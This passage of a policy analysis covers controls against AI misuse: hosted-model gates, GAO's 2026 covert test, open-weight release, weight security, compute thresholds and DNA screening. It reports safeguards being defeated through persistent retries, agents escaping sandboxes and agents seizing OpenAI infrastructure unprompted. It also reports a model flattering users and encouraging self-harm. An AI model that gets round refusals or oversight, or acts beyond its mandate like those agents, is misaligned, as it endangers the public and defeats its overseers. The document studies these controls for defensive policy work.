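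The first response should be much the same whether the release was deliberate or accidental, because victims need to cut off the system's access and find its copies. After that, the response depends on the cause. If the release was deliberate, police have to find the maker before he tries again, and may need to keep what they know secret. If it was an accident, other developers who use similar models or training need to know quickly so they can stop their own systems. Mistaking an attack for an accident leaves the maker free, and a government that mistakes an accident for a foreign attack could retaliate against an innocent country.

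## Controlling who can use or copy a model

Developers limit who can use or copy a model to try to prevent harm, whereas investigators start work after the harm is done. Developers have the most options while the model's weights stay on their own computers, and lose nearly all of those options if they publish the weights or a thief copies them.

### The gates around a hosted model

Someone who wants a hosted model's help with a crime has to get past several gates. The first are its refusals and its filters, which mostly judge one exchange at a time. That favours people who keep trying. Suppose that a harmful request has a 1% chance of getting past both (an invented figure) and that attempts are independent. Someone who makes 300 attempts then succeeds at least once with probability

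$$1-0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

Providers therefore monitor accounts as well as single requests. If the provider in this example closed the account after ten attempts, the chance would fall to about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from each refusal, and this makes closing the account early even more valuable. In 2024 developers told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, that they monitored how people used their models. GAO noted that one of them bars users who break its rules.

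Closing an account achieves little if its owner can quickly open another. Identity checks make that harder. A provider may ask for a phone number, a payment card, a passport or proof of employment, and the stricter checks also record a name that police can use. People with stolen or borrowed documents can still pass. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. Ordinary sign-up checks did not stop those accounts, which Anthropic found through monitoring.

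Under tiered access, a provider gives most people a limited version of a model and reserves its other capabilities for customers it has vetted. A security engineer and a burglar may type the same question about the same flaw, so refusals and filters can't separate them by the wording alone. Vetting lets the provider consider who is asking, though it takes time and excludes people who have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them.

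### GAO's covert test

In spring 2026 GAO tested how well these controls stopped persistent outsiders. Its investigators used paid accounts on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. MeriTalk reports that they randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario in which an explosive device causes mass casualties, and the other two to one in which an attack on the electrical grid causes economic harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four produced information that could help an attacker, each in under 12 hours. Platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators still obtained the information they sought.

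GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions mistakes in them, including a proposed date that matched no scheduled event, inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, and OpenAI complained that this made it hard to tell which details had come from ChatGPT. GAO referred the company to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had in the end provided usable information.

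A more serious limitation is that nobody tried to do the same job with an ordinary search engine. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the platforms had assembled it within hours "rather than weeks or months". Anthropic objected that the test could not measure uplift without a baseline. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope, so the "weeks or months" figure is not based on a measurement. It also accepted that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare platforms. The test is strong evidence that determined people could get past the safeguards of early 2026, but much weaker evidence that doing so helped them.

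Account monitoring did not work well in GAO's tests. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether these were safety measures or errors. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that one of the companies reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third had been refused. The company's representatives cited this in their favour, but if the refusals all went to one account, the company also had about a hundred chances to notice that something was wrong with the customer.

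All four companies said they had improved their products since the test, and Google also pointed to its usage policy. OpenAI reran the requests that had produced 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Astra refused the prompts behind the three original responses that OpenAI had judged to fall short of its policies. No outsider has verified these results. Rerunning old requests is also a fairly easy test, since a real user who was refused would change his next request.

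SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, replied that it moderates different types of account differently, and that paid American accounts like GAO's carry less risk than free or foreign ones. That may be true on average, but a subscription is cheap for a plotter to buy, and Boko Haram's AI units bought several.

GAO published neither its prompts nor its methods, presumably because they could help someone plan an attack. Anthropic asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards (Scripps News, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*).

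### A hundred plotters among a billion users

The difficulty with screening users more strictly is that plotters are so rare. Suppose that a hosted model has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and that the provider's detector flags 99% of plotters and only 0.1% of everyone else. (These numbers are invented, and the detector is probably better than any real one.) The detector would flag 99 plotters and about a million innocent people.

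If $b$ is the share of users who are plotters, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the rate of false alarms, the chance that a flagged user is a plotter is

$$P(\text{plotter}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

In this example, about one flag in 10,000 would be right. Catching the hundredth plotter too would hardly change that share. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in ten million.

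If the provider closed every flagged account, roughly 10,000 innocent people would lose access for each plotter it stopped. Crime novelists, toxicologists, security engineers and terrorism researchers would be overrepresented among them because their questions most resemble a plotter's, and some of them work on preventing attacks. Passing every name to the police would be worse, since it would expose a million people to suspicion and make the 99 plotters among them hard to find.

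Having people review every flag is also expensive. At five minutes each, a million flags take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for some 50 people. Providers therefore have a reason to run cheap automatic checks first and leave human review for last. Suppose a second program checks each flagged user's whole history, keeps 95% of the plotters and clears 99% of the innocent users. About 94 plotters and 10,000 others remain, and three people could spend half an hour on each of them in a year. Only about one case in a hundred would involve a plotter, but that is a workable rate for an investigator, and nobody would have to lose an account before a person had reviewed the case.

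The layers work this well only if they make different mistakes. If the first program wrongly flags a novelist because she writes about poisonings, the second may flag her for the same reason. Each layer also misses some plotters, probably the most capable ones, since they are also the best at hiding their purposes.

Review also takes time. Reading a conversation a month later does little to stop a plotter who got his answer in an afternoon, although it might still help the police.

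The results are very different for a small group. If 10,000 people apply to use a restricted tool and ten of them are plotters (invented figures again), the same detector flags about ten plotters and ten innocent applicants. Half the flags are correct, and a provider can realistically interview twenty people. This is the best argument for requiring a separate application for the most dangerous capabilities instead of screening the general public.

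### The restricted releases of 2026

Three developers restricted access to strong models in 2026, for quite different lengths of time.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the shortest restriction. Google announced the model on 30 September and at first limited it to trusted organisations working on cyber defence, under a programme called Fairwind, according to El Balad's Arabic news article *جوجل تطلق Gemini 4 Argon عالميا*. *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* (Moon, 2026) reported the wider release on 13 October. *Google Opens Global Public Access to Gemini 4 Argon App* (Okonji, 2026) described it as open to everyday users around the world by 17 October. Defenders therefore had about two weeks' head start, which is long enough to find and fix some flaws, but many organisations take longer than that to install an update.

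Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April only to selected organisations, and what the model did for some of them makes the reasons easy to see. An American official told the Associated Press in June that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems during tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies (KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official was anonymous and the public account has few details, but the claim is not surprising, because Mythos had already completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

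OpenAI has gone furthest in dividing its customers into tiers. Anyone can use GPT-6 Astra, which refuses some security work. Security professionals can apply to a programme called Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for people authorised to test systems by attacking them. On 5 November OpenAI announced a version of Astra trained specifically to find and exploit software flaws (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that only selected Red customers can use it so far, and that OpenAI plans to extend it to the rest of the programme. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, the top level on its own scale.

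OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity. They also used it to write working attacks for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux. The search cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch. If that sum covers the 948 Linux flaws, each cost about $1,300. A criminal group could afford many at that price, so it matters who gets the model in the months before everyone has installed the fixes.

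OpenAI requires extra identity and account security from these customers, because a vetted customer's stolen password would be very valuable. The model also checks in with the company more often when a task looks risky. In a test where it could have attacked a service outside its assignment, it refrained 99.93% of the time without special safety instructions and every time with them. OpenAI ran this test itself, and it covers accidents like July's. It doesn't show what the model would do if a vetted customer lied to it about what he was allowed to attack.

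The Vanguard USA reports complaints from security researchers that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is reasonable, and it becomes more so as open models improve. In Vals's simulated break-ins, a freely downloadable model came within about eight percentage points of OpenAI's restricted one. Denying attackers such a small advantage may not be worth keeping thousands of honest defenders waiting. The case for restricting a model is stronger if it is far ahead of open models, as GPT-6 Cyber may be.

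### Publishing the weights

None of these controls works once a company releases a model's weights. Tse and colleagues call such releases one-directional, because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back. Casper and colleagues give the example of two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss, because people had saved copies on their own machines.

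A developer who is unsure how dangerous a model is has a reason to wait, even if release looks slightly better on balance. Waiting gives up some months of benefit, but a mistaken release cannot be undone as long as anyone keeps a copy. This reason is weaker if a rival is about to release an equally capable model.

#### What does this release add?

That last consideration is the basis of the marginal-risk test. Let $M$ be the models and other tools that people already have, $m$ the new model, and $R$ the risk of serious harm. The test asks for

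$$\Delta R = R(M \text{ and } m) - R(M)$$

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to name the threat, establish a baseline for how large it was without open models, and account for existing defences. That person should then present evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions. When the researchers applied these steps to published studies of misuse, they found that most studies left some out. Two years later, GAO tested hosted models without establishing a baseline.

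The test guards against blaming a new model for what people could already do with a search engine or last year's downloadable models. One of its weaknesses, which OpenAI's researchers noticed, is that small increases in risk add up. If each release raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth (an invented figure), ten releases would multiply it by 2.6, and every developer could truthfully say that its own contribution was minor.

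The choice of baseline also matters when judging how much risk an open model adds. A malicious maker can alter an open model and run it in private, whereas requests to a hosted model can be refused. An open model can therefore add risk even if, as its developer might argue, hosted models are equally capable.

Tse and colleagues suggest deciding how much to test an open model by comparing it with the most capable closed models. Open models that exceed them would get the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, models level with them would get standard tests, and models well below them would get only light measures. This saves effort, but an open model well below the frontier can still be capable enough for some attacks.

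#### Four dimensions of a threshold

For the decision itself, Tse and colleagues propose thresholds based on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Effect of open release |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where people run the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, and no provider is watching |
| Threat source (T) | Who or what could set off the harm | Casual users and well-funded teams get the model on the same day |
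| Enabling capability (C) | What the model makes possible without added safeguards | The developer must count the most that a skilled team could get out of it |
| Societal resilience (R) | How well a society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders get the model as well |

A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Open release makes E, T and C worse, so an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after release, only platforms, defenders and governments can still do anything about it.

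The framework identifies the right questions for a developer to consider but gives no method for combining the answers. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement and do not set a test for each dimension, so two developers could look at the same evidence and put a model in different zones. Resilience is especially hard to apply because, as they observe, a model may be above the threshold for one society and below it for another, but a model released for download is available to all of them at once. A country with good hospitals and well-maintained networks might withstand a release that would do great damage elsewhere. A limit based on the least prepared country would allow hardly any models to be published, while one based on the developer's own country would expose others to a risk they had no say in.

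The framework also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be right about how accidents start, but open release can make one harder to stop. OpenAI could shut down its agents in July only because it controlled the computers they ran on.

#### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, first to vetted testers, then as a hosted service, then as a download for approved people, and finally as published weights. Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. It gave security partners access in a controlled setting, then broadened access through its own service, and released the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues hold this release up as an example, but they included Z.ai employees, so their assessment is not fully independent.

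While the model is still hosted, the developer can see how people use it, including in ways it did not foresee, and can still change its release plans. Defenders also get time to prepare. But staging can't make the final step reversible. Allowing approved downloads is also risky, since the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked after the company shared them with approved researchers.

After a model is released, the websites that distribute it are the main place where anyone can still check who is downloading it. These sites could ask users to identify themselves, or remove versions stripped of their safeguards. But Tse and colleagues note that the original restrictions on use often disappear when people upload altered copies. A maker who can't find a stripped model on one site may find it on another or get it from a friend. Developers can also hide identifying marks in the weights so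 that investigators can trace an altered copy to its source, though someone can remove the marks with enough effort.

### The case for openness

The discussion so far has mainly been about how open release helps malicious makers. The people who defend open release have serious arguments, and several of them concern safety.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can look for faults and check the developer's claims without asking permission. They can also test the model by attacking it with the same tools a criminal would use. In the experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, only teams with the weights and training data found the model's hidden aim. That result supports publishing training data as well, which most developers of open-weight models don't do.

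Much safety research also depends on open weights. Researchers who study a model's internals need to read and change its internal activity, which a hosted service generally doesn't allow. Most of the work on emergent misalignment in open models, and all of the work on making safeguards resist tampering, needed weights that researchers could alter. Publishing the weights also lets others repeat an experiment years later, when a provider might have withdrawn the hosted version.

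Open models help defenders. A hospital or power company can run one on its own computers, search its own software for flaws and keep the findings private. It doesn't have to persuade a provider that it isn't a criminal, and it can keep working if a provider has an outage or changes its rules. Whether this lowers the overall danger depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to find the flaw, write the update and get everyone to install it.

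Open models also benefit ordinary users. They are useful where the internet is unreliable or where patients' records must stay on site, and people can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. Small firms can build on them for much less than it would cost to train their own.

If a few companies keep every capable model on their own computers, their leaders, or a government that pressures them, decide what everyone else may do with AI. A senior insider with a secretly loyal AI system would then be far more dangerous. Open weights let rival companies, poorer countries and ordinary citizens run their own systems, which no one else can switch off. Someone who worries more about a tyrant monopolizing AI than about a lone attacker downloading a model therefore has good reason to prefer open weights.

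Opponents of open release reply that developers can provide many of these benefits without publishing weights, for example by giving auditors full access, running programmes for researchers and offering defenders a special tier. But a company can withdraw the access it grants, and may be reluctant to grant it to its harshest critics. These arrangements do even less about concentrated power, because the company remains in charge. However, spreading power also gives it to the few people who want to kill indiscriminately, and most people's good intentions are little comfort when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

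Both sides can be right about different models. An open model that is no use for mass killing brings most of the benefits and little of the catastrophic risk. The disagreement is about the most capable models and how confident a developer must be before releasing one openly, which it can't reverse.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

All the restrictions on a hosted model depend on keeping its weights from being stolen or leaked. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, describes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last.

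| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
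| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Some of the measures are ordinary good practice, such as reducing the number of people who can access the weights and keeping all copies on a few closely watched systems. Others rely on the large size of the files. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a hundredth of a one-gigabit connection, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about two weeks instead of a few hours, giving security staff more time to notice. When the RAND team wrote, no developer could reach the highest level of protection, and the team expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to do so.

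A small group of malicious makers would usually fall in the second or third class, so a company that met SL3 would stop most of them from breaking in. Stopping states matters too, because a small group could get a model that a foreign agency had stolen and leaked.

Developers' own statements put them at around RAND's third security level. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security with its Claude Opus 4 model. It said the measures should protect the weights from criminal gangs, terrorist groups and most insiders, but excluded highly sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. xAI claimed the same year that its security was enough against motivated non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or computer attacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up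 or automate AI research. SL2 looks low for models that could help with such attacks, because RAND's definition of it doesn't include stopping an experienced criminal team.

These are the companies' descriptions of themselves. The companies have a good excuse for not publishing the details, which would help a thief, but outsiders mostly have to take their word for it.

RAND's levels also rest on the assumption that an attacker's skill depends on his staff and budget, which is becoming less true. If a model can find flaws for $1,300 apiece, ten people may be able to run an operation that used to need a hundred. In OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual computers and run code on the computers hosting them. OpenAI used the findings to repair its software and tighten its network security, so the capability also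 helps defenders.

AI agents are a new kind of insider. They work around the clock inside the company that develops them, on computers connected to its most valuable systems, and in July some agents took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure without being told to. To protect its model weights, a developer now has to guard against its own models as well as its staff and outside attackers.

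## Controlling computing power and laboratory materials

Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Chips and laboratory materials are harder to spread because companies have to make, sell and deliver them, and governments can regulate any of those steps.

### Why governments can count chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Chips are physical, so sellers can withhold them from particular buyers. Officials can measure and verify how much computing power a buyer has. Finally, very few companies can make the chips. ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits,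 TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of them.

Controlling computing power depends on the scale of the training run. If a chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP needs about 3,200 for the same period. Suppliers notice orders for thousands of chips, but not an order for eight.

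### Exports, tracking, cloud customers and reporting

American rules on chips have changed often, so the dates in this table matter.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US export licences for advanced AI chips going to China | In force since October 2022; partly relaxed in January 2026 |
| US licensing of chip exports to most of the world | Issued in January 2025, withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Location checks on exported US chips | Proposed in Congress in May 2025; not law by early 2026 |
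| Identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies | Proposed in January 2024; not final by early 2026 |
| Reports to the US government on the largest training runs | Ordered in October 2023, withdrawn in January 2025 |
| EU notification of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP | In force since August 2025 |
| California's duties for models above $10^{26}$ FLOP | In force since January 2026 |

The export licences are meant to slow a rival state, and they also cover much of the equipment for making chips. Since January 2026, American officials have been able to consider sales to China of some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case.

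A licence covers the first sale, but a buyer can resell the chips to somebody who could not have got a licence. The Chip Security Act, the tracking bill in the table, would require exported chips to have some way of confirming where they are. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time $t$, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

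$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. This could expose a smuggled chip, though it would not show what anyone was running on it.

People who can't buy chips can rent them from cloud companies. A 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was aimed at foreigners, so it would have done little about a malicious maker living in the United States.

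The withdrawn reporting rule was part of an executive order by President Biden. It applied to training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, or above $10^{23}$ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. In June 2026 he asked companies to give the government voluntary access to their models, but did not require them to seek approval, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

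### Two thresholds, and how they age

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold as chips and training methods improve. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

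Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 is over both thresholds and GPT-5 is over only the European one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, is at an estimated $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about a tenth of the Californian threshold and just under the European one. That estimate is too rough to be sure the model is below the European threshold.

A fixed threshold loses its grip on any particular capability as training methods improve. If a capability needs $C_0$ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of $r$ each year, then after $t$ years it needs

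$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}$$

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that needed $10^{26}$ FLOP needs $10^{25}$ after about 2.1 years and $10^{24}$ after 4.2. By then a developer could train a model with that capability while staying well below both thresholds. The tripling rate is an assumption close to the central estimate by Ho and colleagues. Across their range, each tenfold drop would take 1.4 to 3.9 years.

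Cheaper chips make the problem worse. At the price per operation of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, $10^{26}$ FLOP costs about $170 million and $10^{24}$ FLOP costs about $1.7 million. If chips also deliver twice as many operations per dollar every two years, $10^{24}$ FLOP would cost about $400,000 after 4.2 years.

A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up with a dangerous capability, but it would then cover more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, because companies also use more compute every year for ordinary purposes. Eventually it would cover some models from small firms and universities. Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power when it answers. A threshold based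 only on training compute doesn't count the computing power used to answer.

Malicious makers who adapt an existing model use far less computing power than any of these numbers. The open model that learned competition mathematics from 1,000 examples trained for 26 minutes on 16 chips. Even at full speed, those chips could have done only about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations in that time, or one 400,000th of the European threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and hardly any fine-tuning comes close to that.

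Running a model doesn't count towards a training threshold, and the computation involved is small anyway. The 64 chips listed for running Kimi K3 would have to work continuously for more than twelve years to perform $10^{25}$ useful operations.

### Which makers compute rules reach

Rules on computing power apply to the big companies and states that train large models from scratch. They barely affect the small maker, a more likely threat, who downloads a model and fine-tunes it on a few rented chips. Identity checks by cloud companies could give the police a name to look for, but the company would have no obvious reason to suspect him, since thousands of honest customers rent the same hardware. He may not need to rent chips at all if a smaller model is good enough.

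The rules could still affect him through the companies whose models he downloads. The AI Act exempts open models from some duties, unless it classes them as posing a systemic risk. Export controls may delay what he can get, because they limit how much compute Chinese developers can use, and those developers release many of the best open-weight models. The delay would be hard to measure, because companies short of chips also have a strong reason to train more efficiently, and anyone can copy a published method.

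The thresholds work better against accidental loss of control than against deliberate harm. The companies whose agents are most likely to cause a serious accident are mostly those that train models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and they have known premises that inspectors can visit.

### Screening orders for DNA

Some attacks need materials that a model can't supply. Biologists can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want, or print it in their own laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser. Synthesis turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) treats it as the main place to intercept misuse.

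A DNA manufacturer that screens its orders checks each one for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other dangers. If it finds one, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose own company screens its orders, describes this process and asks the government to make it compulsory. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a competitor that skips it may win the customer.

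Scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus chemically, and companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. The first official guidance, in 2010, was voluntary. In 2024 the White House required life science researchers to buy from companies that screen, as a condition of federal funding, but President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, before the main requirements had taken effect.

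#### The American policy of November 2026

The replacement policy arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Anyone who receives federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order above a short minimum length, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, will check the screening software and test suppliers by playing the part of an attacker. New benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

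A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's main weakness is that it covers only people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A malicious maker working alone is also unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy can protect against such a person only if suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers, which it encourages but does not require.

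*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays experts' comments to *Science* on new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies to new benchtop machines and leaves many older ones in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy the older machines back, but they don't have to.

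Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. The Senate's version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers generally, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the term that starts in January 2027.

#### Britain and the European Union

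Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024 that asks suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The Straits Times reports that ministers have been considering making screening a legal requirement, perhaps by amending existing laws.

The European Commission proposed a stricter law, the Biotech Act, in December 2025. It would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Full negotiations on the main regulation had not begun by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. That summer, member states agreed on a position for a companion directive, which The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* describes as dealing with modified micro-organisms and organ processing.

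At the end of 2026, no compulsory screening rule covering the whole market was in force in the United States, Britain or the EU.

#### How much screening catches

Only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). This count probably understates the protection, because large suppliers are more likely to screen and some companies may screen without saying so. In China, which has no national screening rule, large suppliers such as BGI say they follow the industry's common standard.

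But suppliers that screen can still miss orders they should stop. Zakaria and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material that effective screening should have stopped. These included 12 of the 13 members of the industry's own screening consortium, the companies that have tried hardest. The result supports the new policy's emphasis on independent testing.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screened and that nine in ten of those caught a particular order. A supplier picked at random would then catch it 72% of the time. If a buyer tried three suppliers and their results were independent, the chance that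 at least one would fill the order is

$$1-0.72^3 \approx 63\%$$

But the chance that at least one would catch it is $1-0.28^3$, or about 98%. Persistence helps the buyer if suppliers only refuse orders, but if they also report him, each further attempt gives the police another chance to find him. The American policy's requirement to report flagged orders may therefore matter as much as the refusals. However, a buyer who knew which suppliers were careless would have much better odds.

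### Are physical controls sturdier?

Some advocates prefer physical controls because these don't depend on what any AI company does. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that a dangerous design still has to be physically made, whatever produced it. A DNA supplier can refuse an order whether the customer planned it with a hosted model, an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, or a textbook. The same refusal would stop an AI agent that placed an order on its own. A company can't recall published weights, but a supplier can improve its screening and apply it to every later order.

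The argument also fits attacks that require a chain of steps, because one hard step limits the chance of success however much AI helps with the rest. It works well for biological weapons, but screening is less independent of AI than it sounds. Most screening compares orders with known threats, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that list-based rules may quickly become obsolete as AI tools design new sequences. Suppliers will have to keep updating their software, much as AI companies do with their filters. AI can't do much about an order that never arrives, but it may help a buyer find another way to get the material, and Gronvall notes that ordering synthetic DNA isn't the only way to obtain a dangerous organism.

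One careless supplier can also undo the work of many careful ones. ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, so American rules alone would leave a large gap. Mehta and Hopkins are more hopeful because they estimate that American customers make up 30% to 40% of the market, and foreign suppliers would have to follow American rules to sell to them. They estimate that this could extend the effect to roughly half of the world's orders, if suppliers screen all their customers and not just the American ones.

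In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The letter describes screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The signatories have an interest in saying so, since the cost would fall mainly on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. But the suppliers are asking for the same law, and most legitimate customers would notice only an occasional delay.

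Well-enforced DNA screening would probably be harder to get around than a model's refusals, which a skilled person can remove from a downloaded copy in hours. Screening in 2026 has too many gaps to be that reliable. It also covers only DNA, so it would not have affected the chemical weapon Aum Shinrikyo used to kill people. Governments do have separate controls on some chemicals used in weapons and explosives.

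These controls on materials do nothing to stop cyberattacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to order any materials, and neither did the spies who used Claude against about 30 organisations. Such attackers need computers, but they can rent or steal time on them while staying far below a compute threshold.

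## Law, investigation and defence

Unlike limits on chips and DNA, which apply to anyone who buys them, criminal law deals with particular people. It can prevent an attack only if the police are allowed to arrest a malicious maker while he is still preparing.

### Is making a harmful AI a crime?

The ordinary law of attempts often applies too late. In England, a person is guilty of an attempt only after doing something "more than merely preparatory" towards the crime. Someone who fine-tunes a model for an attack planned months later has probably only prepared. American federal courts require a "substantial step", which can come earlier, but building a tool might still not be enough.

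Terrorism laws apply sooner. Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, concludes in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) that someone who builds a model to help others commit acts of terrorism is already committing the offence of preparing terrorism, even if nobody has used the model. If prosecutors can't prove the maker's intent, they may still be able to charge him with possessing information useful to a terrorist, provided that he specially adapted the model to give instructions for attacks. Hall thinks possession could be hard to prove when a person only uses a model over the internet. It should be easier with a downloaded model, because the whole file is on the maker's computer.

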